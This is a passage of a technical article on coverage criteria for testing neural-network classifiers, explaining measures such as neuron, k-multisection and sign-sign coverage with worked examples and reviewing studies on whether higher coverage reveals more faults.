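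Value-sign coverage was 100% on nine of the ten networks, but the researchers had not specified how the condition neuron must change. Without such a rule, any two inputs that meet the requirement for one condition neuron also meet it for every other one in the layer, so the high scores mean less than they seem to.

VGG16, a photograph classifier with millions of neurons, was too large for the researchers to list every pair, so they sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial. These experiments show that the search finds failures close to correctly classified pictures, but not that the coverage requirements helped, because the researchers didn't run a search without them using the same amount of computation.

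The computation required also grows quickly. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the linear-program method to a classifier for small pictures of clothing. The score started at 0% even with 100 starting pictures, because the tool doesn't check them against each other. Ten attempts produced three tests and raised the score to 0.0034%. The first success added 0.00086 percentage points, and at that rate full coverage would take about 116,000 successful attempts. A typical linear program had more than 100,000 constraints.

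### Combinations, paths and important neurons

Neuron coverage can't detect that two neurons have never been on together, such as the "red" and "nose" neurons in the clown example. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018), a paper by several of the DeepGauge researchers, addresses this with t-way coverage. For every group of t neurons in a layer, it considers all 2ᵗ on/off combinations:

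Sparse coverage = (groups for which the tests produce all 2ᵗ combinations) ÷ (number of groups)

Dense coverage = (combinations that the tests produce, added up over all groups) ÷ (2ᵗ × number of groups)

The paper's example has four neurons, which form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 combinations. The tests produce all four combinations for four of the six pairs, so sparse coverage is 66.6%. They produce 20 of the 24 combinations, so dense coverage is 83.3%.

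*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) combines this idea with MC/DC. It takes two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and requires all four on/off combinations for each pair among the three. Larger groups soon require too much computation. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the combinatorial approach supports only two-way interactions, although real systems typically have much higher levels of interaction. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that large models still require a lot of computation.

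Path coverage was meant to connect the criteria to the network's decisions. *Themis* (2024) credits a tool called DeepPath with the first criterion based on chains of connected neurons through successive layers. *NPC* (2022) argues that earlier criteria consider neurons within a layer but not how the layers work together to reach an answer. Its neuron path coverage uses only critical decision paths, made up of the neurons in each layer that matter most to a particular decision. It groups inputs that share the same decision logic, then measures coverage by which neurons are in the path (the structure-based variant) or by their values (the activation-based variant).

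Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, also object that earlier criteria add up neurons without asking whether they affect the answer. Their method starts with the network's output score for an input and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. A neuron in layer i receives this much relevance:

R(j) = sum over neurons k in layer i + 1 of [a(j) × w(j, k) ÷ (sum over all neurons h in layer i of a(h) × w(h, k))] × R(k)

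Here a is a neuron's activation and w(j, k) is the weight from neuron j to neuron k. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose neuron k has a relevance of 10, and two neurons feed it with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 4. Their contributions are 6 and 4, so they receive the same amounts of relevance. A third neuron with an activation of 50 and a weight of zero would receive none, although it would count as highly active under NC.

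The method adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the top m neurons. It then groups the training activations of each one into clusters, choosing the number of clusters automatically, and requires a test for every combination:

Importance-driven coverage = (combinations of clusters that the tests reach) ÷ (number of combinations)

Ten neurons with three clusters each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, regardless of the network's size. But a neuron that matters only for rare inputs, such as dark roads, contributes little to the total over the training data, so the method may leave it out.

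### How the lists of requirements grow

The tenth digit classifier that Sun and colleagues trained has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, 378 in all. The table counts the requirements for these layers, including requirements that no input can meet.

| Criterion | Requirements | If every layer doubles in width |
|---|---|---|
| NC, SNAC or TKNC | 378 | × 2 |
| NBC | 756 | × 2 |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 378,000 | × 2 |
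| SS, SV, VS or VV | 22,852 | × 4 |
| Two-way dense coverage | 58,256 | about × 4 |
| Groups of two neurons and one in the next layer | 887,813 | about × 8 |
| Chains with one neuron per layer | 2.3 billion | × 32 |
| All activation patterns | up to 2³⁷⁸, about 6 × 10¹¹³ | squared |

KMNC has the longest list of requirements among the criteria whose lists grow in proportion to the number of neurons, because the tester chose a large k. Its list is also longer than the sign-sign list in this network, but the sign-sign list is longer in wider networks.

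### Which criteria include which

Sun and colleagues say one criterion subsumes another if every test suite that scores 100% on the first also scores 100% on the second. Safety coverage, which requires a test for every activation pattern, is at the top of the resulting ordering.

| A full score on | Guarantees a full score on |
|---|---|
| Safety coverage | Sign-sign coverage |
| Sign-sign coverage | NC |
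| Value-sign coverage | NC, TKNC |
| Sign-value coverage | KMNC, NBC |
| Value-value coverage | KMNC, NBC, TKNC |
| KMNC | NC |

Sign-sign coverage includes NC because each sign-sign requirement needs the decision neuron to be on for one of its two inputs. Safety coverage includes sign-sign coverage because it requires a test for every activation pattern, including the two patterns produced by any pair of inputs that meets a sign-sign requirement.

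The relations between the value-based criteria and KMNC, NBC and TKNC hold only if the tester picks a suitable rule for what counts as a change. KMNC needs a separate rule for each slice, and the comparison with NBC considers only the upper boundary. Full safety coverage doesn't guarantee full KMNC. Only seven activation patterns occur in the three-neuron layer, so seven tests can cover them all, but seven tests reach at most seven of a neuron's 1,000 slices.

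A criterion that subsumes another need not find more faults. Suppose the network errs only when the earlier neuron, with a range of 0 to 10 and k = 5, has an activation between 9.4 and 9.5. Tests with activations 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 give full KMNC but find no error. A single test at 9.45 gives full NC, the weaker criterion, and finds the error. Many inputs can meet the same requirement, and subsumption does not determine which of them a suite uses. It also compares only full scores, so it does not rank a suite with 60% sign-sign coverage against one with 90% NC. Stricter criteria usually need more tests, and a larger suite may find more failures just because it is larger.

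### Requirements that no input can meet

A score below 100% can mean that the tests missed something or that some requirements are impossible to meet. The example neuron has an impossible requirement. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so if its training minimum is 0, no test can reach the region below that minimum, and its NBC can't exceed 1/2. Usman and colleagues report an NBC of 0.58% and a SNAC of 1.16% for LeNet-5, a digit classifier. The NBC is exactly half the SNAC, as it would be if no test reached the lower region of any neuron.

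A single neuron can make many sign-sign coverage requirements impossible to meet. If a decision neuron has only positive weights and a bias of 1, its sum is always at least 1 and it never switches off. If the layer before it has 100 neurons, that makes 100 requirements impossible, one for each neuron. Top-k coverage can also have impossible requirements, because a neuron whose activations are always much smaller than its neighbours' never reaches its layer's top k.

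The same test set can also get very different scores. Usman and colleagues scored the standard test sets of several networks, including LeNet-1 for digits, ResNet20 for small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.65% |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 23.81% | 13.99% | 52.94% |
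| KMNC, k = 10 | 95.0% | 98.75% | 62.35% |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 60.23% | 71.16% | 43.54% |
| NBC | 0.87% | 5.55% | 2.01% |
| Sign-sign | 5.77% | 24.66% | 27.60% |
| Value-value | 100% | 99.63% | 46.88% |

LeNet-1 looks fully tested under NC at threshold 0 and value-value coverage, but almost untested under NBC and sign-sign coverage. Ma and colleagues, however, report an NBC of 43.3% for a network of the same design on the same 10,000 digits, perhaps because the two teams trained it or counted its neurons differently. Usman and colleagues report that LeNet-1's TKNC falls from 88.57% at k = 10 to 1.0% at k = 1,000. By definition, TKNC can't fall as k grows, because a neuron in the top 10 is also in the top 1,000, so their tool must measure something else under that name.

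Usman and colleagues interpret TinyTaxiNet's low scores as a sign that its simulator-generated test set may not have tested the network enough. That may be right, but the NC figures also fit a network of 34 neurons in which 11 never switched on. If no input can switch those neurons on, better tests won't raise the score. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity when their tool's coverage display shows a neuron that no test activated. They say that either the network doesn't need the neuron and developers could remove it, or the tests are inadequate.

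A programmer can often read an unexecuted line of ordinary code and see why no input reaches it, but a neuron's weights rarely show why no input activates it. The check is easy for a neuron in the first hidden layer. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the largest possible sum is the bias plus all the positive weights, and if that is below zero the neuron never switches on. The sums for deeper neurons depend on which earlier neurons are on, so showing that no input activates a deeper neuron means proving a property for every input. That is exhaustive verification, with the same worst-case difficulty as before. Even when some input does activate the neuron, that input may be an image of random noise that the network would never receive in use.

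## What can a test suite with full coverage still miss?

A score of 100% shows that every requirement can be met, but the network can still fail on inputs that the tests left out. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show this and small enough to check completely by hand.

### Full scores on a faulty network

The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and computes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

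h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

u = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

The output u must stay below 0 for every input in this square.

The test (1, 0) gives hidden activations of 1 and 0, and the test (0, 1) gives 0 and 1. Each hidden neuron is on for one of the tests, so neuron coverage (NC) is 100%. Scaling within the layer leaves these activations unchanged, so NC is 100% at every threshold below 1. The two tests also give full top-1 coverage. Both tests pass because u is −0.5 for each.

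k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) needs more tests but is no better at finding the error. Suppose each neuron's activations on the training data ran from 0 to 1, and k is 1,000. A thousand tests spread along each axis of the square reach every slice of both neurons. On an axis one of the inputs is 0, so u is never above −0.5, and all 2,000 tests pass. The same works for any k. Points on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 fill the slices with half as many tests, and u is exactly −0.5 for every one.

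Now add (0.5, 0.5), which turns both neurons on, and (0, 0), which leaves both off. With the first two tests, the suite covers all four activation patterns of the hidden neurons. The new tests give −0.5 and −1.5, so they pass as well. (A neuron counts as on here only if its output is above zero. In the definitions of Sun and colleagues, a sum of exactly zero also counts as on. Both neurons would then be on everywhere in the square, and a single test would cover the only pattern.)

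The input (1, 1) gives u = 0.5, which violates the requirement.

### Finding the failing input by other methods

A verifier can go through the activation patterns one at a time. With both neurons on, u is x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, and its largest value in the square is 0.5, at the counterexample (1, 1). With only one neuron on, u can't exceed −0.5, and with both off it is always −1.5. If the requirement had been u < 0.6, these four maxima would have proved it for the whole square.

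Within each pattern u is linear, so its largest value lies at a corner of the region. Testing the four corners of the square would therefore have answered the question. But any one input from the region is enough to cover the pattern, and (0.5, 0.5) is in the middle. If each pixel of a 28 by 28 picture can vary within a small range, the possible inputs form a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. Verifiers use linear programming because it finds the corner with the largest value without listing them all.

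Random testing also does well on this network. The failing inputs form a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), which is one eighth of the square, so 23 uniformly random inputs have a 1 − (7/8)²³ = 95.4% chance of including a failure. The first input almost certainly brings NC at threshold 0 to 100%, since both of its coordinates will be above zero. A tester who stopped at full coverage would miss the failure seven times out of eight.

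Random testing works here because the failing region is large. If the network had ten inputs and ten hidden neurons, with u equal to the sum of the activations minus 9.5, only about one input in 3.7 billion would fail. Linear programming would still find a failing input at the corner where every input is 1. Sun and colleagues drew 100,000 random pictures within 0.1 of a digit image for each of ten classifiers, and found adversarial examples for only one classifier. The other nine either had none that close to the image or had too few for random sampling to hit.

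Sign-sign coverage (SSC) does require a failing input if it includes the output. To cover the pair formed by h₁ and u, the suite needs two inputs between which h₁ switches and u changes sign, but h₂ does not switch. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) do this for h₁, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) do it for h₂. Any suite that meets these requirements includes an input that makes u zero or more, and every such input breaks the rule.

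Pairing neurons contributes little here, because NC would also require a failing input if u counted as a neuron. SSC catches the failure because one of its requirements happens to be the opposite of the safety rule. If the rule were u < 0.4 instead, the tests (0, 0.8), (0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) would give full SSC with u at −0.7, −0.7 and 0.1. All three would pass, but (1, 1) would still fail. A classifier's answer changes when one class's score overtakes another's, which can happen without any score crossing zero.

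### The assumption that inputs are interchangeable

Coverage rests on an assumption that *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) calls homogeneity: either all inputs that cover the same part of a program cause an error, or none do. If that were true, one test per part would be enough. The paper's second reason for using coverage is that a high score makes the tests more diverse and so more likely to reach rare errors.

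In ordinary code, a programmer writes a branch to treat a group of inputs alike, so there is some reason to expect those inputs to pass or fail together, though they don't always. Li and colleagues point out that a neural network has no obvious structure of this kind. In the two-neuron network, (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) each turn on both neurons, yet one passes and the other fails.

They also offer a way to measure how far the assumption holds. Record 1 for each input that passes and 0 for each that fails. The variance of this result, which measures how much it differs from input to input, splits into two parts:

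total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' pass rates

If the inputs in each group either all passed or all failed, the first part would be zero, and you could tell from an input's group whether it fails. For random inputs to the two-neuron network, the total is 7/8 × 1/8, or 7/64. The table shows how much of this total different groupings account for.

| Grouping | Groups | Share of variance between groups |
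|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | 4 | 0% |
| Each activation cut into halves | 4 | 43% |
| Each activation cut into tenths | 100 | 89% |

Grouping inputs by activation pattern does not separate passing inputs from failing ones here, because a random input almost always turns on both neurons, so nearly all inputs fall in one group. Dividing both activations into tenths works much better, because only the five small squares crossed by the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 contain both passing and failing inputs. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a network with 378 hidden neurons would have up to 10³⁷⁸. KMNC avoids this growth by counting each neuron's slices separately, which gives 20 requirements here instead of 100. As a result, tests along the axes can cover every slice without entering the corner where both activations are high.

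Li and colleagues describe the same conflict in general terms. The more precisely a grouping predicts failure, the finer it has to be, and the harder it is for a small sample to represent it. Their method groups inputs by activations in the last hidden layer and uses the groups to estimate a network's accuracy. A few failures within a group are acceptable for that purpose, but even one would disprove the claim that a passing test clears the whole group.

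*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also rejects the homogeneity assumption for neural networks and disputes the claim about diversity, since more diverse inputs don't necessarily raise coverage. In the two-neuron network, no input added after (1, 0) and (0, 1) can raise NC, however different it is from them.

### Where adversarial examples lie

Adversarial examples make the problem worse for image networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a short paper, reports from a preliminary exploration that adversarial examples lie throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, while the available natural inputs are very sparse in it.

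DeepXplore compares activations in a digit classifier with 268 neurons. Dividing each neuron's range into two halves gives up to 2²⁶⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰, although many of them may be impossible. The 70,000 pictures in MNIST can reach at most one combination each. A tool that generates tests therefore has an almost unlimited supply of new combinations to reach, most of which no natural picture produces.

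If adversarial examples are common throughout these regions, a tool that alters pictures by following gradients will find failures almost wherever it searches. Coverage will rise too, because the altered pictures reach new regions, but the higher coverage need not be what produced the failures. Li and colleagues conclude that the fault-finding ability reported for high-coverage testing more likely comes from the adversarial search. Results in *DeepXplore* fit this explanation, since the tool found more disagreements between networks when it ran without the coverage term.

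A passing test gives little evidence about nearby inputs. A region that contains a correctly classified picture may also contain an adversarial version of it, and the coverage requirement counts as met whether or not it does.

Natural failures may differ from adversarial ones. If a steering network misreads most dark roads, similar inputs will tend to fail together, and the homogeneity assumption could be more accurate. Results on adversarial examples can't show whether this is true of natural failures. As *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* notes, most coverage studies validated their criteria on adversarial inputs, and a criterion that responds to such inputs doesn't necessarily help find natural failures.

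### Neurons in combination

The two-neuron network fails only when both activations are high at once, and criteria that score each neuron separately don't require a test where both are high. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) attributes this gap to the earlier criteria's assumption that each neuron is an individual computing unit, and argues that the assumption often doesn't hold for modern networks.

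Combinatorial criteria can help, but a suite that fully satisfies them can still miss a failure. In the ten-neuron network, suppose ten tests each set one input to 0 and the other nine to 1, and an eleventh sets every input to 0. These tests give full two-way coverage because they produce all four on/off combinations for every pair of neurons. The largest u is 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, and all eleven pass. Testing all 1,023 patterns in which at least one neuron is off would give full nine-way coverage, and every test could still pass. A test of the remaining pattern, with every neuron on, also passes if each input is 0.9.

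The score of a single neuron also depends on details that have no effect on what the network does. Multiply the weight into h₁ by 100 and divide the weight out of it by 100:

h₁ = ReLU(100x₁)

u = 0.01h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

The altered network produces the same u as the original for every input in the square, but the same tests can give the two networks different coverage. With DeepXplore's scaling, the test (0.1, 1) covers h₂ in the original network and (1, 0.1) covers h₁, so NC is 100%. In the altered network, h₁ has the larger activation on both tests, so NC is 50%. KMNC doesn't have this defect, because each neuron's training range grows along with its activations.

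### How little it takes to reach 100%

NC can reach its maximum almost as quickly on trained networks as on the two-neuron network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that two inputs gave 100% NC on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. The test used DeepXplore's code with its lighting changes and a threshold of 0. At that threshold most of LeNet-1's neurons are on for most inputs, so the first input leaves few to cover. DeepXplore went on to find many more inputs on which the networks disagreed, but none of them could raise NC because it was already at 100%.

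The paper also gives an average NC of 30.5% for ten random inputs on three digit classifiers, again at a threshold of 0. That is hard to reconcile with the result from two inputs. The 30.5% is also exactly the average of the figures that *DeepXplore* published for its three digit classifiers at a threshold of 0.75, so the stated threshold of 0 is probably a mistake.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on their ten digit classifiers. They picked 25 MNIST test images at random and replaced every pixel value of exactly 0 with a random value between 0 and 0.1. This suite reached almost 100% neuron coverage on all ten networks but contained no adversarial examples. They concluded that high neuron coverage isn't enough to increase confidence in a network that has to be safe.

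The change to the pixels suggests that the coverage score included the input pixels as neurons. If so, a single altered picture would cover all 784 pixels, which would make up about two thirds of the neurons in the network with 378 hidden neurons.

A few tests can also cover most of the hidden neurons. Suppose each of the 378 is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others. Each new test then halves the expected number still uncovered, to 189 after one test and about 0.4 after ten. Real neurons aren't independent, and some are rarely on, but the calculation shows why the coverage score rises so fast. However, 25 tests reach at most 25 activation patterns, out of as many as 6 × 10¹¹³.

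### Wrong answers that nobody notices

A coverage score includes every test that ran, whether or not its output was right. In the two-neuron network, the rule u < 0 is the oracle. Without it, a tester could run (1, 1), see an output of 0.5 and a coverage report of 100%, and have no reason to suspect an error.

Comparing several networks' outputs is only a partly reliable way to find errors. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that the method accepted some mistakes that the networks shared and flagged several correct answers as errors. On average, 483 of the paper's own 550 generated tests made the digit classifiers disagree, but the number of real errors among them is uncertain.

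Li and colleagues, in their paper on conditioning, describe a hospital that wants to use a foreign supplier's network to judge whether MRI images show malignant tumours. The hospital's patients and equipment may differ from those in the training data. It can collect plenty of scans, but labelling each one correctly may take specialists, laboratory work and sometimes a biopsy. The hospital could compute neuron coverage on all the scans without these labels, but it still wouldn't know how many of the network's diagnoses were wrong. The network's own confidence isn't a safe guide either, because Li and colleagues found that using it to choose which scans to label works very well when the network suits the new data and much worse when it doesn't, which is when the hospital most needs the check.

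A test suite with full coverage can also miss anything the network never learned. Suppose the safe value of u in the small network should also depend on a third quantity, such as whether the road is wet, but the developers left it out. No neuron responds to that quantity, so no structural requirement involves it, and a suite can meet every requirement with tests on dry roads alone. Foretellix gives a similar example of a driving network that was never trained on left-hand traffic.

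Ordinary code coverage has this weakness too, because it measures only the branches that exist, not one the programmer forgot to write. A programmer can at least compare the code with its specification, line by line. Exhaustive verification wouldn't reveal that wet roads had been left out either, unless the property being verified included them. Even with a correct proof that u stays below 0 for all values of x₁ and x₂, the car could still skid on a wet road.

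## Do test suites with higher coverage reveal more faults?

A suite with full coverage can miss a failure, but a coverage score would still be useful if suites with higher scores usually found more faults. Researchers can test this by measuring the coverage of each suite in a collection and counting the faults it finds. The answer depends heavily on which suites they compare and what they count as a fault.

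### Adding adversarial examples

The main evidence in favour of coverage comes from the DeepGauge experiments, in which coverage rose on most criteria when Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images. The table gives the results for LeNet-4 with 10,000 adversarial examples added to the 10,000 test digits. They made the examples with CW or another attack, JSMA, which raises the score of a chosen wrong class until the network picks it.

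| Criterion | Test digits alone | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |

Coverage scores rise when a test produces activations that earlier tests did not. Adversarial examples often do that, but an image of random static probably would too, and the network's output on static would not be a fault. Showing that the criteria respond to failures would have required a control group of images altered as much as the adversarial examples but still classified correctly. If those images raised coverage just as much, the increase could not be attributed to failures.

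Failures can also occur without unusual activations, and vice versa. CW examples barely changed NBC on VGG-19, and they didn't raise SNAC at all on LeNet-4 or the larger LeNet-5. Conversely, the noisy digits that Sun and colleagues tried reached almost full neuron coverage with no adversarial examples.

Usman and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the experiment with their tool, DNNCov. To hold size constant, they kept every suite at 1,000 digits and replaced up to 100 of them with adversarial examples. As the adversarial share grew, the network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.5%, so failures rose from about 18 to about 115. Scores rose for ten of the 14 criteria and settings they tried and stayed about the same for the other four: neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.75, and value-value coverage.

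Most of the criteria respond to adversarial examples, even when the size of the test suite is fixed. How strongly they respond is harder to tell, because the summary chart divides each criterion's change by the range of its changes. A criterion that rose by a tenth of a percentage point can look the same as one that rose by twenty points. This experiment also lacks the control group, so it can't show whether the criteria respond to failures or only to unusual pictures.

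### Why the size of the suite matters

Adding a test to a suite never lowers the suite's coverage or the number of failures it finds. Coverage and failures will therefore rise together in any study that mixes small and large suites.

The DeepXplore digits show how strongly suite size can affect both coverage and the number of failures found. The full set of 10,000 test digits covered many more neurons than ten random digits did. The networks misread between 1% and 1.7% of the test digits, so ten digits would usually include no failures, while the full set would include between 100 and 170. The larger suite would find more failures even if coverage were useless as a guide.

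Usman and colleagues found that on LeNet-5, neuron coverage and TKNC reached their maximum with 10% of the test set, while KMNC, NBC and SNAC rose more gradually as tests were added. They suggest that the last three may therefore be better indicators of a test set's quality. That may be right, but these three would also correlate better with failures in a study that mixed test sets of different sizes, simply because they keep rising with size for longer.

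Software researchers have debated the same question for ordinary code. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many mutants each suite detected. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate mistake, such as "<" in place of "≤". Among suites with the same number of tests, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and mutants detected, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict detection any better.

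*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-wrote, disputes their handling of size. It argues that size is not really a confounding variable and that sorting suites into groups of equal size is unrealistic. A programmer who aims for 90% branch coverage keeps writing tests until they reach it, rather than fixing the number of tests first, and the extra tests are part of how the target helps. Holding size fixed removes that benefit from the comparison.

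Whether test suites should be compared at equal size depends on what limits the testing. For an image classifier, the limit is usually the work of labeling pictures by hand. A tester who can label only 400 pictures needs to know which 400 to choose, and comparing suites of equal size answers that question. If a tool generates the tests and checks the outputs itself, no one has to label anything, and it would be fairer to give each method the same computing time.

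### What counts as a fault

In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) define a bug as any imperfection in a machine learning item that makes the system behave differently from how it should. The imperfection can be in the data, the training program or the underlying software framework. A test reveals only a wrong output, not the imperfection behind it, so researchers comparing test suites have to count something easier than bugs.

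Wrong outputs are the easiest thing to count. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) defines the fault detection rate as the share of the selected inputs that the network misclassifies. Its method picks pictures for which the network's activations change a lot when the picture is slightly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. When the method selected 5% of the candidates for a digit classifier, the classifier got 81.8% of the selected pictures wrong, about 20 percentage points more than with rival methods. This helps someone who wants failing pictures for further training, but the rate would be just as high if all the failures had the same cause.

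Usman and colleagues deliberately planted a backdoor in a digit-recognition network. They added a white square to the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 training digits, so that the trained network would read any digit with the square as a 7. The network classified 98.6% of ordinary digits correctly, but only 10.4% of digits with the square, which is about the share of digits that really are 7s.

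Suppose a suite has 100 digits with the square, ten of each kind, and the network reads them all as 7.

| What the researchers count | Count for this suite |
|---|---|
| Misclassified pictures | 90 |
| Different pairs of true class and wrong answer | 9 |
| Planted defects | 1 |

Huang and colleagues would count 90 faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* treats each pair of true and predicted classes as a type of fault, which would give nine. Someone who knew about the white squares would count one fault.

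The coverage criteria also responded differently to this defect. Usman and colleagues used suites of 1,000 digits and replaced up to 100 of them, this time with digits that carried the square. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, much as it had with adversarial examples. But coverage rose for only five of the 14 criteria and settings: KMNC at both settings, NBC, SNAC and one version of TKNC. It fell slightly for four, including neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, and didn't change for the other five.

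NBC rose partly because many of the poisoned digits had the same effect on the network. In the clean suite, no boundary region received more than about one input, but in the suite with 100 poisoned digits, about 65 inputs reached the same region. NBC counts that region once, so it would be nearly the same with one poisoned digit as with 65. This makes it suitable for counting defects, since there is only one here, but insensitive to the number of failures.

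Planting defects solves the problem of counting faults because the researchers know exactly what they planted. But like mutants in ordinary code, planted defects may not resemble natural ones. A network that reads every digit with a white square as a 7 has learned a single clear-cut rule. Natural mistakes often occur on images that would confuse a person too, such as a 4 that looks like a 9, and the activations for those images may look ordinary.

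### Natural mistakes

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short 2019 paper, found adversarial examples throughout the space the criteria divide up. Its experiments on natural inputs found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified, according to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. A second group got a similar result with misclassification rates.

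The diversity study went further by estimating faults as well as failures. It tested six combinations of datasets and networks, and the datasets included CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View).

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy | Misclassified test pictures | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 1,215 | 85 |
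| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 82.93% | 1,707 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

The digit networks are much less accurate than those in *DeepXplore*. This gave the researchers many mistakes to sort, but a weak digit classifier's mistakes may not be typical of those made by networks people would use in practice.

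To estimate the number of faults, the researchers collected every training and test picture that the network misclassified. They ran each one through VGG-16, a separate photograph classifier, and described the picture with 512 numbers taken from its internal activations. They added two more numbers, for the true class and the class the network predicted. Then they compressed these lists and ran a clustering algorithm, which groups pictures that lie close together and sets aside those that fit nowhere. They tried more than 500 settings for each network, kept the ones that gave the most clearly separated groups, and counted each group as one fault.

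They checked this by trying to repair the faults one at a time. For the ten largest groups on each CIFAR-10 network, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the group, and tested it on the other 15%. The original network had, by definition, misclassified all these pictures. After retraining, the 12-layer network got 66.6% of the held-out pictures right on average, compared with 27.7% of the pictures in other groups. For ResNet20 the figures were 69% and 29.8%.

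This is decent evidence that the groups are meaningful, but it doesn't prove that each has its own cause, since repairing one group also repaired more than a quarter of the pictures in the others. The grouping also uses the true class and the wrong answer, so pictures of cats that the network mistook for dogs will tend to be grouped together. Retraining on some of them could help with the rest just by making the network more likely to answer "cat". The check covered only the largest groups, and the smaller ones may be less coherent.

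### How coverage did

The researchers drew 60 random subsets of the test pictures at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000). They counted a fault as revealed if the subset contained at least one picture from its group. For each subset they computed seven coverage scores: neuron coverage with a threshold of 10%, KMNC with 1,000 slices, NBC, SNAC, TKNC with k = 3, and two versions of surprise coverage, which measures how unusual a test's activations are compared with those from training. They also wanted to include sign-sign coverage and importance-driven coverage, but couldn't get the published software to work on their networks.

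For each size and network, they calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and faults, which compares the ranking of the 60 subsets by coverage with their ranking by faults. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because the subsets in each comparison are the same size, size can't produce the correlation.

Each score was checked for a positive, statistically significant correlation in 30 cases, covering six combinations at five sizes each. The table also includes two measures of how varied the pictures are, which don't use the network being tested.

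| Score | Positive significant correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the pictures' features | 10 |
| Geometric diversity of the pictures | 30 |

The seven coverage scores succeeded in 18 of 210 cases, while chance would produce about five at the usual 5% significance level. There may be a weak relationship, but the successes are inconsistent. Three of TKNC's four come from the 12-layer network, and both of neuron coverage's come from LeNet-5 on MNIST. On LeNet-1, SNAC had a correlation of −0.28 for subsets of 100 pictures and 0.27 for subsets of 200, both statistically significant, so a tester couldn't tell from these results whether to aim for high or low SNAC.

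The researchers conclude that people shouldn't rely on coverage, as currently defined, to detect as many faults as possible. That seems right for random subsets of natural images.

### Does diversity do better?

Geometric diversity uses the same 512 descriptive numbers from VGG-16. Each picture is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and the score measures how much room the points spread over:

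G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

Here V is a table with one row of numbers per picture, and det is the determinant, which in this case gives the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the rows. With only two numbers per picture, two very different pictures might have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and G is 1. Two similar ones might have (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and G is 0.01. If two pictures have identical rows, G is 0, so the researchers remove duplicates first. (For subsets with more pictures than there are descriptive numbers, they need a layer of VGG-16 that supplies more numbers, because G would otherwise always be 0.)

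The diversity score correlated positively with faults in all 30 cases, which seems to favor it over coverage, but the correlations were modest. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 on the four model and dataset combinations other than ResNet20 with SVHN. The square of 0.39 is 0.15, so on those four combinations diversity accounts for at most about 15% of the variation in how the subsets rank on faults.

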